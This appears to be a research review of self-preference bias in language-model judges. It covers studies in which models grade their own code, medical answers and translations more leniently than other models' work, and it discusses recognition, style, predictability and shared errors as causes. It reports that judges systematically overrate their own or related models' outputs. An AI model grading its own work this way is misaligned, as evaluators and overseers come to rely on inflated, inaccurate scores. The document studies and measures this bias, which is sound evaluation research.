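*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether favouritism persists when the judge only has to decide if an answer meets a specific criterion. Twelve models from five families answered the questions and graded all the answers. On two of the benchmarks, a program can check every verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each of its 5,685 code tests counted as a criterion, so the judge had to read the code and predict whether it would pass each test.

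Their measure uses only criteria that an answer really fails. Let $O(j,g)$ be the share of model $g$'s failures that judge $j$ wrongly marks as passes, and let $U_j$ be the set of models outside the judge's family. The ratio is

$$R_j=\frac{O(j,j)}{\frac{1}{|U_j|}\sum_{g\in U_j}O(j,g)}$$

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is in general.

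On IFEval the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47. Eleven of the twelve were above 1, but only Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen3 235B (1.30) were clearly so. Strong models fail too rarely for a precise estimate. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from 7 wrong passes among 32 failures, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. For very lenient judges, the ratio can't rise far above 1. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

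The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the twelve judges were clearly above 1. The table shows five judges. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the difference between the two error rates multiplied by the share of tests that the judge's own code failed. It estimates how many points self-preference adds to the judge's own pass rate, ignoring any tests the judge wrongly marks as failures.

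| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed (%) | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed (%) | Ratio | Points added to own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 has a ratio of 20 and is also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own code failed only 337 tests, about 0.5% of everything it graded, so wrongly passing 128 of them hardly affected its overall accuracy. Its ratio is large mainly because it almost never wrongly passed unrelated models' code. Llama 4 Maverick has a much smaller ratio, but self-preference added over three times as many points to its pass rate as to GPT-5's, because Llama's code failed far more tests and the gap between its two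 error rates applies to all of them.

GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot than other models' mistakes. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest, where it wrongly passed none of its own failures. On tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. So difficulty explains part of the ratio but probably not all of it. The shared-test comparison doesn't fully control for difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test in different ways, one with an obvious crash and the other with a subtle error.

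### Ratios for other models in the family

The published family ratios on LiveCodeBench are 11.9 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for GPT-oss-120B. Pombal and colleagues define these ratios as excluding the judge's own answers, but the numbers are consistent only if they include them. In a separate comparison in the paper, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 5.49 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's. Dividing GPT-5's ratio for its own code, 20.15, by 5.49 gives 3.7 for GPT-oss-120B's code alone, and the average of 20.15 and 3.7 is 11.9.

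The same correction gives GPT-oss-120B a ratio of about 12 for GPT-5's code, twice its ratio for its own code. Both OpenAI judges therefore wrongly passed nearly 40% of GPT-5's failures. This could be family preference, or GPT-5's errors could be especially hard for these two judges to find. Either way, GPT-oss-120B would be a poor replacement for GPT-5 as a judge of GPT-5's code.

### Medical conversations without an answer key

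HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them matters of opinion. No program can check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the standard. They also calculated a shift in points for each judge and candidate by taking the judge's score minus the standard score, then subtracting the judge's average difference over all twelve candidates.

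| Judge | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on HealthBench | Shift in own HealthBench score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 | +2.6 |
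| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

Five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench. Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures but 24% of unrelated models' failures, the opposite of what it did on code. The published family ratios for the two Llama judges were also below 1, at 0.72 and 0.78.

The ratio and the shift in points can give opposite results for the same judge. Scout was stricter about its own failures than about others', yet its score for itself was 2.6 points too high relative to its scores for other models. Scout's answers were the weakest of the twelve, and a lenient judge adds the most points to weak models because they have more failures to overlook. This can't explain GPT-5's bonus of 4.6 points, since its answers were the strongest, and it can't fully explain Gemma 3 4B's bonus. That judge gave at most 1.6 extra points to the two weaker Llama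 models, but 8.5 and 5.8 to its stronger relatives, Gemma 3 12B and 27B.

Self-preference was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals and global health, where the odds of a wrong pass rose about twice as much for the judge's own answers as for other models'. The estimate for conversations that test communication was larger, at 6.5 times, but its interval runs from 1.1 to 38.

### Ranking medical answers

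When Ansari and colleagues' eight models ranked one another's medical answers, they placed their own an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The models ranked second to sixth overall were 1.25 positions apart on average, so a shift of that size could easily change their order.

In a ranking of eight, moving up 1.22 positions means beating 1.22 more of the seven rivals, which adds 17 percentage points to the win rate. The earlier estimate of about 1.2 positions for a sibling's answers also comes to about 17 points, compared with Awuni and colleagues' 6.7 points. The newer models may be more biased, but the format could also explain some of the gap, because Ansari and colleagues' judges had to rank every answer without ties, while more than half of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons ended in ties.

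Each judge also scored the answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness. The score bias in this table is the judge's average score for its own answers minus the other judges' average for the same answers. The conversion above gives the win rates implied by the other judges' rankings.

| Judge | Own answer's win rate, own ranking (%) | Own answer's win rate, other judges' rankings (%) | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points out of 5) |
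|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5 | 48 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7 | 62 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 86 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2 | 20 | +0.73 | +0.64 |

Terra looks heavily biased towards itself by rank but harsh on itself by score, probably because it is a strict grader. Suppose the other judges give Terra's answer 4.3 and its rivals 4.2, while Terra gives its own answer 3.6 and its rivals 3.0. Terra scores its own answer lower than the other judges do, but still ranks it first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B shows the opposite pattern. It scored its own answers generously, but they were too weak to come first often, even in its own rankings. The rank measure is the best of the three for detecting favouritism, because it compares judges on the same answer and doesn't depend on how generously each judge scores.

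The five general criteria made little difference to the bias, which averaged 1.26 positions when the judges ranked 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer lowered the bias by only 0.09 positions. Across medical specialties, the average ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but this variation could be due to chance.

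The type of task mattered more. The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. With the same ranking method, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias fell from 2.94 to an average of 0.89.

### A modest effect in child-safety grading

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models respond unacceptably to prompts involving risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's overall response quality.

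In one study, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the response came from the same family. If an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of rejecting a response, a related one would have about a 23% chance. The paper calls this a same-family effect, but every same-family match in the regression was a model grading its own responses, so the result measures self-preference.

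The effect didn't change the broad order of the models, which is unsurprising given that Opus 4.6 failed on 7% of prompts and GPT-5.4 on 58%. But Gemini, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 all failed on 32% to 34%, so a seven-point bias could easily determine their order if Gemini were the only judge. In the actual benchmark, Gemini's scores had a weight of only 5%.

### Two studies that found no average self-preference

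*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. Each model did this at three levels of reasoning effort. Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886. Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and their own 0.864. For the same answers, same-family judges gave scores about half a point out of 100 lower, on average, than judges from the other family. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores.

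The judges had an official answer for 16 of the 24 questions, which seems to have kept them in agreement. On a subset of 12 questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping any official answer changed almost nothing. Removing the official answers too raised scores by 7.4 points out of 100 and made the judges much less consistent. Official answers could plausibly protect against favouritism, but the study doesn't compare own-family and other-family scores without them, so it doesn't show that they removed a bias.

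The study was also small, with only one model per family. A two-point bonus, like GPT-5's on code, would be hard to detect with 24 questions. The essays, where style should matter most, all received nearly the same marks, so they provided little evidence about favouritism.

The average self-preference of 0.003 points in Chae and colleagues' story-element experiment leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With all ten judges, the average was 0.181 points, which looks significant if every judge is assumed to have the same bias. But a judge that gives everything the same score can distort the estimate, because it will seem to favour its own selections if other judges rate them poorly. When Chae and colleagues let the bias vary between all ten judges, the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44 and the average was no longer significant. The spread between judges was 0.41 points,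 so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was fair.

### Why the estimates differ

The grading format itself has some effect on self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested nine open-weight judges on IFEval using pairwise choices, single numeric scores, and yes-or-no verdicts given one at a time or all together. The judges had the same criteria in every format, but self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison and about equal in the others, possibly because a judge can recognise its own answer more easily when another model's is next to it. That explanation also fits the large effect in the medical rankings, where judges saw all eight answers together.

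The effect of rubrics is harder to assess because rubrics vary so much. General headings such as "accuracy" and "completeness" did not reduce favouritism in the medical rankings. Specific criteria that a program could check didn't remove it on LiveCodeBench either, because the judge still had to work out what the code would do. An official answer may help more because it leaves the judge less to work out, but confirming this would require an experiment that removes the answer and measures favouritism directly.

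Whether a judge shows self-preference can depend on the estimator. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five judges whose votes set the standard on HealthBench, which hid some of its bias. Its self-preference ratio was 1.00 with its vote included and 1.26 without it. When the researchers compared only answers of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. In the child-safety study, a simple comparison of failure rates showed no strong sign of favouritism, but the regression did.

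A judge's settings also affect its ratio. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 by default and about 1.6 with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high, even though its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. A more accurate judge can therefore have a higher ratio, as GPT-5 did on code.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses a stricter estimator. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges to correct for preferences that all the judges share but people don't. Most pairs of related models still showed a positive bias, so the effect also appears when human ratings are taken into account.

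The table lists the main estimates in their original units, except for siblings on LiveCodeBench, where it gives corrected ratios. "Ratio" means the ratio of wrong passes, where 1 is neutral.

| Study | Grading format | Kinship | Effect | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Pairwise comparison | Same family, different model | +6.7 | Percentage points of support |
| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval | Yes-or-no criteria | Same model | 0.98 to 1.47 | Ratio |
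| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Yes-or-no criteria | Same model | 0.83 to 20.15 | Ratio |
| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Yes-or-no criteria | Sibling (two OpenAI judges) | 3.7 and about 12 | Ratio |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Yes-or-no criteria | Same model | 0.71 to 1.54 | Ratio |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Yes-or-no criteria | Same model | −2.1 to +10.9 | Points out of 100 |
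| Ansari and colleagues, questions | Ranking of eight | Same model | +1.22 | Positions |
| Ansari and colleagues, questions | Ranking of eight | Same family, including the judge's own answer | +1.27 | Positions |
| Ansari and colleagues, consultations | Ranking of eight | Same model | +0.53 to +0.62 | Positions |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off | Same model | 0.70 | Odds ratio for "unacceptable" (1 is neutral) |
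| *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* | Marks, mostly with an official answer | Same model | −0.5 | Points out of 100 |
| Chae and colleagues | Score from 1 to 7 | Same model | +0.003 | Points on the seven-point scale |

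## Finding out what a related judge responds to

A stylistic fingerprint can show that student S learned from a relative of judge J, but J may not respond to the habits that make up the fingerprint when it grades S. A classifier uses any regularity that separates models, including ones that don't affect a judge's scores. If the fingerprint itself inflates S's scores, an evaluator could reduce the inflation by rewriting the answers in a different style, and perhaps predict it from how similar two models' styles are. Rewriting won't help if the inflation comes from something else that relatives share, such as the same mistakes.

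A judge might favour text from a related model because it recognises the text as related, prefers the style, can predict the text easily, or makes the same errors as the model that wrote it. These explanations overlap, since a familiar style is also predictable, and there is some evidence for each.

### Recognition

The best-known evidence that models can recognise their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. When shown two news summaries and asked which one it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries raised both models' accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

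That doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning taught the models to pick their own summary out of a pair, and they may have kept picking it when asked about quality instead. The researchers also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, and these fell on the same line. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning had no misleading side effects, but the result would also fit a model that uses the same surface features to answer both questions.

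Recognition is a poor explanation for preference leakage, because the judges in Li and colleagues' study couldn't recognise their students. When Gemini was asked which of two answers came from a model trained on its data, it was right 44.2% of the time. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, although it favoured its own students much less than Gemini did. Llama was right 29.8% of the time, which is so far below 50% that it looks like a consistent mistake rather than guessing. But if Llama usually attributed its students' answers to the wrong model, it can't have favoured them because it recognised them.

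The trained classifier reached 82.4% accuracy, so the text did contain the information. Asking a judge to name its student tests only what the judge can report, and the same features could still affect how it rates quality.

Pombal and colleagues found a much stronger link between self-recognition and self-preference. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then grouped the judges' own answers by their replies. On code, judges wrongly passed failures they recognised as their own 1.88 times as often as unrelated models' failures, but passed their own unrecognised failures only 0.72 times as often. The difference was smaller for medical conversations (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error on IFEval. The code result could also arise if judges claim programs because they look correct and pass them for the same reason.

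Telling a judge who wrote an answer affects the scores it gives. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections of story elements with another model's selections that the judge had scored alike without knowing the source of either. They then showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, by about 0.4 points out of 7 on average. The selection's actual source made almost no difference.

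Real names have less consistent effects. On one of Panickssery and colleagues' two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. The other collection showed no clear difference. In the medical rankings, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference. Ansari and colleagues therefore describe the bias in their blind rankings as an affinity for a model's own kind of output rather than recognition. I think that description fits preference leakage too, because the judge there sees no labels and apparently cannot identify its students.

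### Style

If judges respond to style, removing it should reduce leakage. Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time. "Style" here includes tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation, and "wording" means the choice of synonyms and the order of phrases. The table gives the leakage score, in per cent, for each pair of teachers.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
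|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording changed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Gemini 2.0 replaced it as judge. Gemini 2.0 had taught none of the students, yet the scores for the original answers are close to the AlpacaEval scores with the real teacher as judge. Replacing a teacher with its successor evidently doesn't remove much of the bias.

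Removing style halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair but lowered it by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Li and colleagues describe the effect of wording as minor. That's true for Llama and Gemini, but for GPT-4o and Gemini, changing the wording lowered the score by 6.3 points, about three quarters as much as removing style did. One reason may be that every version passed through Qwen3, which probably replaced some of the students' habits with its own whatever the instruction was. A control in which Qwen3 rewrote the answers without being told to remove anything would show how large this effect is.

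Rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues say that the meaning stayed intact but don't report checking it. A general loss of quality wouldn't necessarily matter, because both judges see the same rewritten answers. But if Qwen3 introduced an obvious error into one of the two answers, both judges would choose the other one, regardless of its teacher model, and the leakage score would fall for reasons unrelated to style.

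*Beyond the Surface* handles this problem better, though it studies self-preference rather than leakage. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in a pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. The paper measures bias as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate outside judges gave those answers, so any change in quality should affect both rates. With the attractive style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5 7B's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The paper checked whether the meaning had changed by comparing embeddings before and after rewriting, which could easily miss a changed number or a lost caveat.

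The same study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on a shared set of conversations. Their self-preference was then 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions released by their developers. We would expect this drop if judges respond to style, because models trained on the same answers will write more alike. But shared training could also make their standards of judgement more alike, so the result doesn't isolate style.

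In one test, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias. Li and colleagues collected human-voted comparisons that included students of GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly sided with the student's answer than wrongly rejected it. This gap was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias in some pairs of models, but an evaluator can't count on paraphrasing to remove that bias.

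### Predictability

A judge can also be sensitive to patterns that nobody has named or thought to remove, and its log-likelihood for an answer reflects all of them at once. Awuni and colleagues recorded each judge's log-likelihood for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, so the judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of related text.

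They then tested whether this accounts for family preference. In a regression controlling for quality, style similarity and length, a shared family had a coefficient of 0.299, or about 35% higher odds of winning. When they added the judge's log-likelihood for the answer minus its log-likelihood for the competing answer, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The likelihood difference clearly predicted which answer the judge would support.

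Awuni and colleagues tested a general measure of similarity, comparing embeddings of the judge's and the candidate's writing, and found no detectable relationship with the verdicts (p = 0.91). Embeddings may miss specific habits such as lists or hedging. A text's embedding is also the same for every judge, whereas its log-likelihood depends on the probabilities that the particular judge has learned.

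Awuni and colleagues warn, with good reason, against reading the 61% as the share of family preference that predictability causes.

- Something else may cause both. Suppose a developer trains all its models on answers with numbered lists, and they come to reward lists as well as write them. A judge from that family would find its relatives' lists predictable and would also prefer them, without predictability having any influence on its verdict. Adjusting for likelihood would still shrink the family coefficient.
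- Predictable text may be better text. A clumsy or mistaken sentence is often an improbable one, so part of what the adjustment removes may be a legitimate judgement of quality.
- The coefficients of two logistic regressions aren't strictly comparable. Adding a useful predictor can change the other coefficients even if it has nothing to do with them. This usually makes them larger, so it probably didn't produce the drop, but it does mean that the percentage isn't a share of anything.

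Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that predictability doesn't fully explain why judges wrongly pass their own answers. They divided the answers into quarters by how predictable they were to each judge, then compared the judge's own failures with unrelated models' failures in the same quarter. In the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' code. The ratio for medical conversations was only 1.03. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. Matching by quarter is also coarse, since a judge's own code may still be the most predictable within its quarter.

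A stronger objection is that many judges don't favour their own text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 questions from AlpacaEval. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

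LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Yang and colleagues had the models generate their answers by taking the most probable token at each step, so each judge's own text should have been highly predictable to it. If predictability decided the verdicts, nearly all 20 should have favoured their own answers.

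The standard of quality could be wrong in some of these cases. For example, if GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude judge would appear to underrate its own. That could explain one or two of the negative results, but explaining nine would take many such errors. A judge may instead mark down some of its own writing habits, and the developer's training could plausibly cause this by rewarding self-criticism.

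### Shared errors

Related models can also make the same mistakes, regardless of writing style. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so if it has learned a wrong answer, it will pass any candidate that gives that answer.

A judge can score two equally accurate candidates differently even if style has no effect on its scores, because one candidate may share more of the judge's mistakes. For example, a judge might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, while candidates A and B each answer 60 correctly. Both candidates are right on 50 of the judge's 70 and on 10 of the 30 it gets wrong. On those 30, A repeats the judge's wrong answer 15 times and B does so 5 times. If the judge passes answers that match its own and fails the rest, A scores 65 and B scores 55.

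Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' answers overlap in this way. Counting agreements isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement we would expect from two independent models with the same accuracies:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\,\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

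Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option. The average probabilities they give the correct option are $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, and $n$ is the number of options. The first term of $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means perfect agreement.

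Suppose two models pick the same option on 75% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.097/0.347 = 0.28. If each is 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.333 and CAPA is 0.63. The less accurate pair is much more similar, because accuracy explains less of its agreement.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

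Across all the candidates, judges gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good judges resemble good candidates. After adjusting for each candidate's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and always statistically significant. Similarity therefore accounted for 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores (the square of the correlation). The effect was generally weaker for larger judges. The adjustment uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so it may have missed real differences in the quality of the free-text answers.

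Judges gave higher scores to similar models from other developers too, so an evaluator who excludes every known relative may still have a judge that shares a candidate's blind spots. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that every candidate had failed, so any passing verdict was a mistake. The verdicts of five judges from five different families still agreed more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 on these tests and 0.31 on IFEval.

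Shared errors also can't account for much of the favouritism in writing tasks, where there is often no fact to get wrong. Roytburg and colleagues found self-preference beyond their control baseline in translation and instruction following, where a shared factual error is a less likely cause.

### Using a fingerprint to predict inflation

Several of these results count against using a fingerprint to decide how many points to deduct, with larger deductions the closer S's style is to J's. The students of GPT-4o and Llama had distinguishable styles, but their leakage score was about zero. Chae and colleagues' story selections were recognisable, yet the judges showed no clear self-preference on average. In Yang and colleagues' study, some judges were biased towards their own text and others against it, even though a judge's own text is the closest possible match.

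Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the distance between two models' fingerprints predicts how much one inflates the other's score. The closest evidence is Awuni and colleagues' likelihood analysis and Goel and colleagues' correlations. Both measure something specific to the judge, which is probably why they predict its verdicts better than a general similarity score does. For now, an evaluator can use fingerprints to decide which judges to suspect, but not to calculate how much to lower the scores they give.

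A direct test of how well inflation can be predicted would need students of many teachers, with different shares of each teacher's text in their training data. For every student and judge, researchers would measure the fingerprint distance, the judge's log-likelihood and CAPA, and then how much more the judge favors the student than unrelated judges and human raters do. They should fit the relationship on some teachers and test it on others, because Rawat and colleagues' detection thresholds worked much less well for unfamiliar teachers, and a formula for inflation could fail in the same way.

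Finding the cause would take a different experiment that changes the style and keeps the author fixed. A student of T and a student of an unrelated teacher, U, could answer the same questions, and an editor could rewrite each answer in both T's style and U's. Raters who don't know the source would check that the versions are equally good. If J gives extra support to answers in T's style, whichever student wrote them, style is the cause. If it gives extra support to the answers from T's student in either style, J is responding to the content. To separate the effect of predictability from that of recognisable style, researchers could write many neutral paraphrases of one answer and compare J's support for those to which J assigns the highest and lowest probability.

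The rewriting would have to be thorough, because in the follow-up to Zhong's experiment, having teachers imitate one another shifted their students' fingerprints only modestly. The experiment would also have to be large. Detecting a five-point difference in win rate 80% of the time takes about 1,600 independent comparisons for each version, twice the number of questions in AlpacaEval.

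## Checking tests and reference answers written by a model

Student S can still have an unfair advantage after an evaluator replaces judge J with an unrelated model, if a model related to S wrote the test questions or reference answers. Researchers have measured this fairly directly for models that take tests they wrote, but the evidence on reference answers is more scattered.

### Models that write their own tests

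In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation benchmark. Each model wrote 200 passages in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote the passage graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers ranked the translations of each passage by grade, then averaged the ranks.

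They measure self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. Gemini averaged 1.222 on its own benchmark, 1.509 on GPT's and 1.457 on Claude's. The mean of the last two is 1.483, so Gemini's self-bias is −0.261, a gain of about a quarter of a place. GPT gained 0.29 places and Claude 0.55. Every model came first on its own benchmark, including Claude, which came last on both of the others.

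As in the earlier comparisons of judges, the measure also includes the rivals' bias toward themselves. A gain could also come from Gemini actually translating its own passages better, in which case the grades are right but the passages are a poor sample of Bemba.

To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues had MetricX-QE, an independent model for scoring translations, grade the passages the three models had written. They also had the three models grade translations of passages written by people. The table shows what fraction of a place each model gained in the ranking.

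| Model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grades the answers | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes and grades | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The results from Xu and colleagues clearly show that models gain from grading, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that the biases from writing and grading compound. All three models gain more from doing both than from writing alone, but only Claude gains more from doing both than from grading alone. The comparison is also imperfect, because the passages differ and a 1-to-6 scale probably produces more ties than MetricX-QE does.

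### Why a model does well on its own passages

According to Xu and colleagues, repetition explains much of a model's advantage in translating passages it wrote. They compared passages using chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores of each passage's five closest matches. Gemini's Bemba passages scored 35.8 against each other and about 32 against GPT's and Claude's, even though the instructions asked for variety. A model with a limited command of Bemba apparently reuses a few familiar constructions, which it can then translate more reliably than other models can.

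In extreme cases, the text breaks down into repetition. About 22% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara passages repeated four-word sequences at least ten times, as did 6% of GPT's. One of Gemini's Aymara passages, about mobile phones, kept repeating the word "lurawinak", but Gemini's translation finished the sentence normally. Such repairs are rare, as Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 90% of its broken Aymara passages, compared with 94% for the other two models. Claude wrote no broken passages and still had the largest gain when it both wrote and graded, so breakdowns can't explain much of the bias.

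The researchers then tested whether more varied passages would help. From each model's 200 passages in Bemba and in Aymara, they chose the 50 that most resembled its other passages, the 50 that least resembled them, and a random 50.

| Model's role and passages | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes, most repetitive | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Writes, random | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Writes, most varied | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
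| Writes and grades, most repetitive | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Writes and grades, random | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Writes and grades, most varied | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Choosing varied passages instead of random ones lowered the advantage a model gained from writing the test by 0.04 to 0.10. When the models also graded the answers, choosing varied passages helped Gemini's benchmark but made almost no difference to the other two. An evaluator who filters the questions therefore still has to address bias from the model that grades the answers.

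### Whether the problem extends to common languages

These figures may exaggerate the problem for most evaluations, because few evaluators need a model to write passages in a language it writes badly. Xu and colleagues chose such languages because strong models translate common ones almost perfectly. In their Chinese-to-English test, each model gave itself the highest average grade, but by less than 0.1 points. The gap may be small only because near-perfect grades leave little room for favouritism.

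Reversing the direction is more informative. When the models wrote passages in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, the gains ranged from −0.14 to 0.15, with no consistent pattern. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the English passages. But variety can't explain why the gain from grading alone also disappeared in this direction, because people wrote the passages for that test in both directions. The judges may recognise or prefer their own English more than their own Bemba, which would be a bigger problem for ordinary evaluations, where most answers are in English.

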